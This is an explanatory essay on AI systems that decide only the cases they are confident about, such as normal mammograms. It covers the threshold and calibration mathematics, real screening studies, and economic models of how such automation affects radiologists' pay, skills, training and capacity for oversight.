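# What happens to professional work and human oversight when AI handles only the cases it is sure of

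## What it means to automate only the cases an AI is sure of

In confidence-gated automation, an AI system decides a case without a person looking at it when its confidence exceeds a set threshold, and sends every other case to a person. Cases the AI decides alone are called cleared, and those it sends to a person are called deferred. The cases may be X-rays, insurance claims or posts that users have reported as abusive. The arrangement requires many similar cases, a decision to make on each, and a numerical estimate of how likely the AI's answer is to be right.

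Breast screening is a good example. Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every few years. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently, which is called double reading. The Berlin company Vara says around 97% of mammograms are read as normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026). In September 2026, Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

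An AI that is less accurate than a radiologist overall can still be accurate enough to handle the cases it is sure of. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this division of work on stored mammograms from 4,463 women with cancer and about 100,000 without. On its own, the AI had a sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) 2.6 percentage points below a single radiologist's and a specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly cleared) 2.0 points below. When the same AI automatically triaged the 63% of examinations it was sure of and left the rest to the radiologist, the combined sensitivity was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone, and the specificity was 1.0 point higher.

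### Whole tasks, some cases, or help with every case

People often confuse three uses of AI that affect a job quite differently. In the first, the AI takes over a whole task. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in primary care, with no clinician interpreting the result. The clinic's staff do the rest of their work as before.

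An AI can also assist on every case, as most radiology software does. It marks a suspicious region or scores the image, and the radiologist still reads the image. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz describes radiologists evaluating every AI output to find the rare one that is wrong. In a variant of this approach, the AI replaces one of the two people who would otherwise read each mammogram, so a person still looks at every one. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system in that role in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

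Confidence-gated automation divides the cases within a single task between an AI and a person. A radiologist still reads mammograms, for example, but fewer of them and a different mix. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses "delegate" for a machine that acts without anyone reviewing its choice, which describes the AI on the cases it clears. In the paper's model, the person decides what to hand over, but in confidence-gated automation the AI's own confidence score decides, so the person never sees the cleared cases or the AI's answers to them.

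### From a score to a decision

Suppose an AI gives each case its most likely answer and a confidence. The operator picks a threshold, say 95%, and the AI decides everything at or above it. Two numbers describe the result, and *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, gives the standard formulas:

- Coverage is the number of cases at or above the threshold divided by the number of all cases.
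- Selective risk is the number of wrong answers among the cases at or above the threshold divided by the number of those cases.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers selective risk too, since the doubtful answers drop out first.

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to set the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and passing a case on carries a smaller penalty, say 0.2. At 90% confidence, the expected penalty for answering is 0.1, so the AI should answer. At 70% it is 0.3, so the AI should pass the case on. The break-even point is 80%. For a yes-or-no question, this means answering "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answering "no" when it is below 0.2, and passing on everything in between, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*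 (2020) explains.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose the threshold drops slightly from 80%, so that the AI answers another 1% of all cases. Each of those cases has about a 20% chance of being wrong, so total errors rise by about 0.2% of all cases. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without checking any answers. This is useful when nobody reviews the AI's decisions, but it works only if the AI's probabilities are accurate.

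That condition is calibration, which means that an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Many AI systems are not well calibrated. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and required each system to give its confidence as a percentage. Google's three Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of the cases. None of them was right more than 79.3% of the time on the half of cases where its confidence was highest.

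A poorly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if it ranks cases in roughly the right order. Claude Opus 5 was right on 75.7% of all the audits and on 83.1% of the half it was surest of. Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they rank cases. GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate, but to reach the same overall reliability target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues caution that such gaps at a single target are noisy, because a system that uses only a few confidence values allows only a few thresholds.

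Chow's rule in its simple form treats all errors as equally bad, but in mammography a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary reading. With a cut-off of 0.2, the rule would clear almost every woman screened, since very few have a one-in-five chance of cancer. If a programme would do 2,000 readings to avoid one missed cancer, and the readers could be relied on to find it, the AI should clear only women whose chance of cancer is below 1 in 2,000. The number of readings worth doing to avoid one missed cancer is a value judgement, and there is no agreed figure. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that it is unclear how to set such a "rule-out" threshold.

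Chow's rule is also based only on the machine's chance of being right. Later methods, called "learning to defer" and beginning with Madras and colleagues in 2018, also estimate the person's chance of being right on the same case and give it to whichever is more likely to be right. Most of these methods treat the person's reliability as fixed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) consider this unrealistic in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, citing an exercise with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

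### Ten thousand mammograms

In an invented example, a programme takes 10,000 mammograms, and 60 of the women have cancer, a rate of 0.6%. The AI is allowed to report an examination as normal but not to recall anyone. At the chosen threshold, it clears 6,000 examinations and misses one cancer among them. The other 4,000 examinations go to radiologists and include the remaining 59 cancers, so the cancer rate among the examinations they read is about 1.5%, roughly two and a half times the original rate. The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold.

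| Examinations cleared | Cancers missed by the AI | Examinations deferred | Cancers among them | Cancer rate among deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 60 | 0.9% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 59 | 1.5% |
| 8,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 54 | 2.7% |

Cancer is more common in the radiologists' pile because many plainly normal images have been removed, but at the middle threshold more than 98 of every 100 women in it are still healthy.

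The middle row is close to what has happened in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study in which an AI tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists still read those examinations and found cancer in 45 of them, about one in 5,800. That figure is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, summarises a more recent prospective study in which radiologists did not read about two-thirds of examinations.

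PRAIM could count its 45 only because people were still reading the examinations. In the invented programme, nobody sees the one missed cancer unless someone rereads cleared cases, and a random check of 600 of the 6,000 has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Otherwise the cancer is found when the woman develops symptoms between screenings, which makes it an interval cancer, or at her next screening, which in Britain is three years later. Mistakes in cleared cases are hard to detect for the same reason wherever people see only what the machine passes on. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies systems that learn from their human experts as they go, assumes that the system gets human feedback only on the cases it has deferred.

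This enrichment comes from letting the AI settle only the examinations it judges normal. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a simulation by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands in which the AI could also recall women. The AI gave each examination a probability of cancer and a separate certainty rating because, as lead researcher Sarah Verboom explains, neural networks tend to be overconfident and the probability alone is a poor guide. It was certain about 38% of examinations, and two radiologists read each of the rest. Since the AI had taken obvious cancers as well as obvious normals, the examinations left to radiologists had a slightly lower cancer rate than the others, 8.6 per 1,000 against 9.8, a difference well within chance. They were still harder for the AI, which was less able to distinguish cancers from healthy breasts in them,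 and younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in this group. A radiologist's remaining work therefore depends on which decisions the AI may make, as well as how many.

### When a threshold moves to a new setting

Whether an AI is well calibrated depends on the population it is used on. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI silently at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds based on data from 2016. Within about two weeks, they found that the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked the women as well as before. Its AUC, the chance that it scored a breast with cancer above one without, was 0.98 in both periods. But the scores had shifted, so the team had to reset the thresholds.

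An error in that direction shows up quickly, as a flood of recalls. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found the opposite error, which is harder to notice. They retrospectively applied a commercial AI to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine, using one threshold for all. Overall, it caught a tolerable 83.8% of cancers. It caught 90.5% on Siemens machines but only 65.7%, or 23 of 35, on Philips machines, whose images it scored much lower for no medical reason. It would have passed 95% of all the women screened on Philips machines as unsuspicious. With only 35 cancers, the true detection rate could be well above or below 65.7%, but a separate threshold for the Philips machines caught only four of the 12 missed cancers. According to the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from other makes.

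*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed using several thresholds instead of one.

Such a failure is hard to notice from the deferred cases alone. Suppose the invented programme buys new machines and the AI, still clearing 6,000 examinations, now misses five cancers instead of one. The radiologists find at most 55 cancers instead of the expected 59, but a count of that size varies by seven or eight from year to year by chance alone. Kelly and colleagues had the same difficulty in London, where the mix of women varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

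### Easy for the AI, hard for a person

An AI that handles only the cases it is sure of leaves people the cases it finds difficult, which may not be the ones people find difficult. Greenwood and colleagues explain that a person and an AI each observe some features of a case and miss others, so two cases that look identical to one can look different to the other. For example, a radiologist may know that a patient moved in the scanner, while the AI may detect a texture that people can't see.

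People and AI miss somewhat different cancers. Of the 95 cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 were missed by at least one human first reader and 8 by the AI. Seven of the eight the AI missed were masses, the most common appearance, and they were smaller on average than the ones people missed. Only seven of the 15 that people missed were masses; others showed as asymmetries or distortions of the tissue. These numbers are very small, and a person would not necessarily spot the cancers the AI misses. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, readers looking at cancers that AI had missed reported no visible lesion 29% of the time, compared with 16% for cancers that human readers had missed.

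How well people do on the deferred cases matters as much as how well the AI does on the cleared ones. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the whole arrangement as a weighted average:

reliability = coverage × (AI's success on cleared cases) + (1 − coverage) × (people's success on deferred cases)

They measured the AI's performance but assumed that people would get 90% of the deferred cases right, while noting that those cases may be harder than average. For some systems, the result depends heavily on that assumption. GPT-5.6 Luna met the reliability target only if people got at least 89% of its deferred cases right, whereas Opus 5 required 69%.

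An evaluation may be able to assume a fixed 90%, but in a working profession the figure depends on who is doing the work and what they have practised on. One question is therefore whether clearing 60% of a task leads to fewer radiologists, the same number serving more women, or different work at different pay. Another is whether radiologists will lose skills they no longer practise (deskilling), and how trainees, who have traditionally learned on ordinary cases too, will acquire those skills (skill formation). A third concerns oversight capacity, the ability of the available people to detect an AI system's errors and take over its work without its help. Vara's monitoring software returns a site to full radiologist reading when the site's detection or recall rates leave their set limits, which protects patients only if the site still has enough radiologists who can read everything.

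## Economic models of jobs that lose some of their tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a collection of tasks and ask what happens to pay and employment when machines take over some of them. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard version. A machine that takes over a task takes work away from people (the displacement effect), but it also makes the product cheaper, which can raise demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (National Bureau of Economic Research) calls this the productivity effect and explains that wages can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Workers' share of the value produced falls either way. New tasks that people do better than machines raise that share again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

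In the invented programme whose AI clears 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms, radiologists lose 60% of their reading if every mammogram takes equally long to read. To restore all of that work, the productivity effect would have to bring in another 15,000 women, since radiologists would then read 40% of 25,000 mammograms. A law firm whose prices fall may find new clients, but a screening programme invites women of certain ages at fixed intervals, so cheaper reading brings in more women only if the programme widens the age range or invites them more often. New tasks would replace some of the lost work, but rereading a random tenth of the cleared mammograms, for example, would add only 600 readings.

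The task model therefore suggests less reading in total. It can't show whether the remaining readings are worth more per hour than the ones removed, because it counts tasks without measuring the skill each one needs.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, begin with two American office jobs that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks compiled stock lists and computed prices. Software could take over much of both jobs, so the task model would expect them to fare alike. They did the opposite between 1980 and 2018 (pay is adjusted for inflation):

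| Occupation | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks left in each job. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, such as flagging items priced below a government support price, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

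Their model ranks all expertise on one scale from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise of 0.7 can do every task rated 0.7 or lower and none rated higher. An occupation bundles tasks together, from generic ones that anybody can do up to the most expert task, and a worker must be able to do every task in the bundle that has not been automated. Bundling is common because some tasks are hard to hand over. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Automation starts at the bottom of the scale and moves up, except that people keep doing generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, because these need almost no training but are hard to automate.

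In an occupation whose most expert task is rated 0.5, the wage rises as automation goes from 0.1 to 0.4, because machines take the less expert tasks and each worker gets more done. When automation reaches 0.5, machines also take the last expert task, and anyone can do what is left. New people enter, employment jumps, and the wage drops to that of other unskilled work. So removing inexpert tasks raises wages, while removing expert tasks lowers wages and raises employment. In the formal model, employment in an occupation that loses only inexpert tasks stays constant, and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up to everyone.

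The model also assumes that demand is elastic, so when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy enough more of it to increase the occupation's revenue. This assumption matters a good deal for screening.

### Scoring expertise by the rarity of words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a number for the expertise in each task. They took it from the wording of two US government catalogues of occupations, one from 1977 and one from 2018. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often, so a rare word that belongs to one field suggests specialised knowledge. "Elasticity" is rare and usually signals economics. "Pernicious" is also rare but turns up in law, literature and medicine, so it is weak evidence of any particular training. The underlying index, from a word-frequency guide for teachers, is

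index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is a word's frequency per million words, weighted by how widely it spreads across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that higher means more expert, averaged it over the words in each task, and averaged the tasks in each occupation.

This is a crude measure. The raw index makes "mop" look like a specialist term, so it was corrected with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. Even after the correction, dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, and executives score too low because the catalogues describe their work in vague, everyday words. But the scores do track pay. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid roughly a third more, or about a fifth more after accounting for how many of its workers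 had degrees.

The two catalogues describe the same task in different words, so Autor and Thompson used an OpenAI language model to turn each description into a point in a 1,536-dimensional space, where descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close to it, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was close to it. They set the cut-off for "close" by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computers.

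Across 303 occupations, a one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise required was associated with an 18% rise in wages. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a 5.1% fall in employment over a decade, relative to other occupations. A 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3% higher wages and 14% higher employment. Autor and Thompson conclude that raising the expertise required shrinks the supply of people who can do the work, while adding tasks raises demand for an occupation's workers.

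Something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. To reduce that worry, Autor and Thompson used only the 1977 catalogue to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, the kind computers were best at. Wages fell where the calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain. The employment evidence from this test is weaker, with an effect that is close to zero in the full sample and becomes clearly negative only when they drop four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Dropping them is awkward because the model assumes that every job keeps some tasks no machine can do, and people worried about AI want to know about the jobs where that assumption fails. Autor and Thompson call the evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

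Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting clerks. Once software had made bookkeeping faster, firms may have had as much of it as they wanted. Rising pay seems to count against this, because weaker demand should push wages down. But if firms kept their most skilled clerks and let the others go, average pay could rise without any individual clerk earning more. Autor and Thompson could not confidently separate changes in who held the jobs from changes in what the same workers earned.

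Demand in breast screening can fairly be called saturated, because a programme needs one result per woman screened however cheap the reading becomes. If using AI to clear mammograms led to fewer radiologists at higher average pay, that alone would not show that the remaining work had become more valuable.

### Does clearing easy cases raise the bar?

If the mammograms an AI clears are those that take less expertise to read, the remaining ones require more expertise on average. The results for the 303 occupations would then suggest higher pay and relatively fewer readers.

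The formal model gives less reason to expect this. In the model, people can enter an occupation only if they can do its most expert task. If AI clears the easy mammograms, the hardest ones remain, and every radiologist already had to be able to read those, so everyone who qualified before still qualifies. Autor and Thompson note that their data analysis uses an occupation's average expertise in place of its maximum. The two may well move together when a job loses whole tasks, but when it loses only the easy cases within one task, the average can rise while the maximum stays the same. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, also ties pay to the most expert task. In that paper, wages change with the expertise that task requires, as long as the market price of each level of expertise stays the same, so a radiologist's pay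 would hardly change.

Radiologists differ in how well they read difficult mammograms. Suppose two readers both get 99% of clear cases right, but one gets 85% of doubtful cases right and the other 70%. If 60% of the cases are clear, their overall scores are 93.4% and 87.4%, a gap of six points. Once the AI takes the clear cases, the gap is 15 points. The employer then has more reason to tell the two readers apart, and perhaps to pay them differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model workers who have different mixes of task-specific skills. In their model, changing the tasks in a job has large and very uneven effects on earnings. A University of Hong Kong case study of the Chinese health-check chain iKang also found that AI changed which kind of radiologist the company needed.

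### Workers, solvers and exceptions

An older model comes closer to confidence-gated automation because it divides work by case. Luis Garicano introduced it in 2000 to explain why organisations have hierarchies, and Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, extend it to AI. Problems vary in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a worker with knowledge of 0.6 can solve the easiest 60%. The worker passes the rest to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up a fixed part of the solver's time, h, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

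n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If a request takes a tenth of the solver's time, she can support 25 workers who solve 60% of their problems, or 50 workers who solve 80%. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own position in such a hierarchy in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and can act as workers or as solvers. What happens to people depends on how much the AI knows:

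- A "basic" AI knows about as much as the old workers. It takes over routine work and moves some people up into problem-solving. The best solvers switch to handling the AI's exceptions, so the people still doing routine work get help from weaker solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain, and the least knowledgeable tend to lose.
- An "advanced" AI knows about as much as the old solvers. It pushes some of them down into routine work. The most knowledgeable still gain, and the least knowledgeable now gain too, because they get cheap expert help.

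A person who knows exactly as much as the AI loses in both cases. Ide and Talamàs illustrate the first case with a 2022 survey of mergers lawyers, in which AI had taken over document review and junior lawyers had moved on to client work and legal analysis.

Confidence-gated automation resembles the arrangement in which AI agents are the workers and people are the solvers. Ide and Talamàs give a formula for what such a solver earns. For a solver with knowledge z and an AI with knowledge a, it can be rearranged as

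pay = (1 / h) × (z − a) / (1 − a)

An expert's earnings depend on how many exceptions she has time for and her chance of solving each one. Take an expert who can solve 90% of all problems and has time for ten exceptions. If the AI solves 60%, it passes on the hardest 40%. She can solve three-quarters of those, so she earns the value of 7.5 solved problems. If the AI improves to 80%, the exceptions are harder and she can solve only half of them, so her earnings fall to 5. That is still far more than the 0.9 she would earn working alone.

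Ide and Talamàs also consider an AI that is only allowed to advise. Total output is then lower, but the least knowledgeable workers do better because the AI helps them without competing for their work. A rule that a person must look at every mammogram has a somewhat similar effect, since it reduces the saving but protects the readers the AI could most easily replace.

Workers in the model either solve a problem or recognise that they can't, so no one ever presents a wrong answer as a right one. The model therefore leaves out cancers missed among the cleared mammograms and the radiologists who might have caught them, and oversight capacity has no value in it. It also assumes more problems than people and machines together can handle, which rules out unemployment. When Ide and Talamàs instead let computing power exceed the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their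 job, while the most knowledgeable still work on what the AI cannot solve. A screening programme with a fixed number of women looks more like this second version, at least for people who only read mammograms.

### Tasks that multiply

The models so far barely address whether losing one task makes a worker better at the others. Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the economist David Autor's account, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the whole product fails if any step in a chain fails, so making one step more reliable raises the value of improving every other step. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe.

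A product that needs three steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, succeeds 73% of the time. Improving one step from 90% to 95% adds about four percentage points. If machines do the other two steps perfectly, the same improvement adds five.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's limited time. When a machine takes one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, which they call the focus mechanism. Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and total output is the product of the four qualities, 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If a machine takes two of the tasks, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, and their qualities multiply to 400. The machine then needs a quality of only 5 on each of its tasks, half the worker's original 10, to bring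 output back to 10,000. A fairly poor machine can therefore be worth using, and the worker's income can rise even though the machine has taken half the tasks. Firms may also adopt several tools at once, because automating one task changes the return from automating the next.

*The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) responds to the claim by Anthropic's chief executive that people will fill their days with whatever AI leaves over. Gans applies the argument to a radiologist, who can spend more time on diagnoses that combine several kinds of evidence once freed from routine triage.

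This argument applies only partly to cleared cases. Within one woman's care, the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so a correct reading achieves little if the biopsy misses the tumour. But a mistake on one woman's mammogram does not spoil the next woman's, which is why Chatrath and colleagues' formula for overall reliability is a sum. An AI that never errs on the cleared cases therefore doesn't make it more valuable to get a deferred case right.

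The extra time can still help. If the AI clears 60% of examinations and the programme keeps all its readers, they have two and a half times as long for each remaining examination. If the programme instead cuts reading hours by 60%, readers have the same few minutes per examination as before, and the examinations are harder. The focus mechanism therefore depends on staffing, and a programme that buys the AI to save money, or because it can't recruit radiologists, has little reason to leave readers the extra time.

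Doing one task can also make a worker more productive at related ones. In *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore adds little to output, and workers keep doing some of the automatable tasks to stay good at the rest. If reading ordinary mammograms keeps a radiologist good at difficult ones, a programme may want its readers to keep reading some images that the AI could clear, and it would then save less than the coverage figure suggests.

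### Easy cases that take an expert

Autor and Thompson's model and the hierarchy model both place people and machines on the same scale of expertise, so machines always take the work that needs the least expertise. But ranking cases by an AI's confidence gives a different order from ranking them by the expertise they need. An AI may be sure that a mammogram is normal, for example, but a person needs years of training to make that judgment.

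An insurer's AI might confidently settle claims that depend on intricate policy wording, because it has processed thousands of similar ones, but defer claims with a blurred photograph or a missing form. Experienced adjusters used to handle the intricate claims, while a clerk can finish the deferred ones with a phone call. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the insurer has removed expert tasks from the job, so pay should fall and more people should qualify for it. The same software, settling the same share of claims, could have the opposite effect at an insurer where the claims it defers are the ones that need an experienced adjuster.

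Mammography probably lies somewhere between these cases. Plainly normal images are easy for both people and AI, but the two miss somewhat different cancers. Some images may confuse the AI because the woman moved, and a new X-ray would settle those. Predicting pay or staffing from any of these models requires knowing how closely the AI's confidence matches how easy people find the cases, which can't be inferred from the share of cases the AI handles.

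Ide and Talamàs's *The Turing Valley* (2024) replaces the single scale with two kinds of difficulty, and solving a problem takes enough knowledge of each kind. An AI with knowledge of (0.9, 0.4) and a person with (0.5, 0.8) cannot be ranked, because each knows more of one kind. Neither can solve a problem of difficulty (0.8, 0.7) alone, but together they can. When an AI defers a case, passing on its findings with the image could therefore be more useful than passing on the image alone, provided the person can tell which findings to trust.

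### Part of one task in a larger job

Autor and Thompson's evidence comes from tasks that disappeared from job descriptions. A task stays in the description when AI clears only some of its cases. Catalogues from before and after the AI would both list interpreting mammograms as a task for radiologists, so the matching method would count it as retained even if the AI cleared 80% of the images. The results for 303 occupations therefore apply to cleared cases only by an analogy that treats clear and doubtful mammograms as two different tasks.

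The effect on the whole job may also be small. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that radiologists spend a minority of their time on diagnosis. If reading mammograms took a third of a radiologist's week, an AI that cleared 60% of them would free a fifth of the week, or less if the cleared images were quicker to read. The radiologist could spend that time on biopsies, meetings and conversations with patients, and the job would not have to be redefined. For someone who reads screening mammograms all day, the same software would take over more than half the work.

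Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price whole jobs, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest. In Gans's model of task bundling, a machine with standardised interfaces splits a job, while one that needs its operator's knowledge of the context tends to widen it. A confidence score attached to an image is a fairly standard interface. Before such scores existed, a screening programme could not easily send hard mammograms to its best readers, because someone had to read them to find out which were hard. Now it can sort them beforehand. One group of radiologists could read the images the AI defers full time while others ran clinics, or a hospital could combine consultations and monitoring the AI in one job, an option Gans discusses.

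In Gans's model, rules that keep a job's tasks together can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated work.

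## Economic models of how expertise is passed on and kept

The models discussed so far take people's expertise as given. They cover what a radiologist's skill is worth and how many radiologists the work requires, but not where the skill came from or how long it lasts. Other models treat expertise as a stock that grows through learning and practice and shrinks through forgetting and retirement.

### Paying for expertise with routine work

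Much professional knowledge is tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully write it down. A junior investment banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model, but choosing the right model for a deal, or noticing an odd figure that passed the standard checks, takes judgement that people mostly acquire by working alongside someone who has it. In exchange for that chance, novices do the expert's routine tasks for long hours and modest pay.

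Trainees have few other ways to pay. A bank won't lend against what a trainee has learned, because it can't repossess that knowledge or easily verify that the trainee has it. An expert who wanted to collect a share of the trainee's later income would face the same difficulty.

A formal model of apprenticeship follows this bargain over many generations. Everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each working expert runs one project with a fixed number of routine tasks. Machines do some of the tasks, and each novice does one of the rest. A novice ends up with exactly the skill of the expert he or she worked for.

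Suppose machines leave two tasks per project to novices. The two generations are equally large, so half of the experts can employ all the novices, and competition keeps only the better half in business. Everyone in the next generation has therefore learned from someone in that better half. In the long run, skill grows in each generation by a factor of

(novices per expert)^θ

where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. With θ at 0.5, two novices per expert give growth of 41% per generation, or about 1.7% a year if a generation lasts 20 years.

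Now suppose better machines reduce the need to 1.5 novices per project:

1. Output rises immediately, because the machines do their tasks better than novices did.
2. Each expert takes on fewer novices, so it now takes two-thirds of the experts to employ them all.
3. A quarter of novices therefore learn from experts who would previously have had no novices at all.
4. Growth falls to 22% per generation, or about 1.0% a year.

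In the model, every novice still has a job, so a count of entry-level posts would show no change. Market forces don't correct the problem. Novices already work for the very best experts for nothing, so they can't keep those places by offering to work for less. An expert who automates also has no reason to consider what a novice would have passed on to later generations. Whether people are worse off overall depends on how much weight they give to the future, because the gains come first and the losses grow.

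A version of the model in which people also discover things for themselves gives numerical estimates. It assumes that output would otherwise grow by 2% a year and that 65% of this growth comes from people learning from one another. The one-off productivity gains in the table come from other economists' forecasts, and the model assumes they will be complete by 2035.

| Entry-level tasks automated | One-off productivity gain | Growth lost each year | Output in 2100, compared with no AI |
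|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71% | 0.05 percentage points | 2.7% lower |
| 30% | 7% | 0.35 percentage points | 14% lower |
| 50% | no forecast used | 0.60 percentage points | not calculated |

The slower growth cancels the initial gain by 2050 in the first row and by 2055 in the second. If junior posts return after one generation, growth recovers, but the lost knowledge is not regained. Output then settles 0.36% below its old path in the first row and almost exactly on it in the second.

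These figures are rough. The 65% is based on estimates that technology from abroad accounts for 25% to 40% of productivity growth. The calibration doubles the midpoint of that range, assuming that learning within a country matters just as much. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.28, another value that economists have used, cuts the losses by nearly three-quarters. The calculation also assumes that all the automated tasks are entry-level and that no new junior roles replace them.

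The model's main result can also reverse. If a task teaches novices nothing, automating it saves money without slowing the spread of expertise. Automation can also increase the number of novices per expert if it frees enough of the expert's time. For example, if automation reduces the novices a project needs from two to 1.5 and halves the supervision, the expert can run two projects and teach three novices instead of two. If automation instead leaves fewer novices per expert, each may get more attention and learn more.

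The apprenticeship model fits an insurance office better than a screening programme. If junior adjusters settle the plain claims while learning from seniors, an AI that clears those claims takes away the work they do in exchange for training. When screening uses double reading, both readers are already radiologists, so the AI takes work from qualified people first. Trainees may still lose practice, but the model can't be used to estimate how much that matters, because it assumes that every routine task gives the same access to an expert's knowledge.

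Automating junior tasks can cause problems even when contracts can pay for training. In another model, everyone can borrow freely and there are two sectors, only one of which has a career ladder, where senior work requires junior experience. Automating junior tasks moves pay from the start of a career to later years. People care about when they earn as well as how much, so fewer of them choose the ladder. If the automation saves only a little money, long-run output falls. Yet any policy that prevented this would make somebody worse off, starting with people who are already senior, who get the higher senior pay without having had years of lower junior pay. The case for subsidising junior posts is stronger in the apprenticeship model, because the market fails there.

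### When checking is the scarce resource

The people who check an AI's work also have to learn their trade. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking. In their theory, the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing improves, but the cost of having a person verify the result can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time and experience. Machines can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check, and the amount of work people can verify comes to limit what the economy gains from AI.

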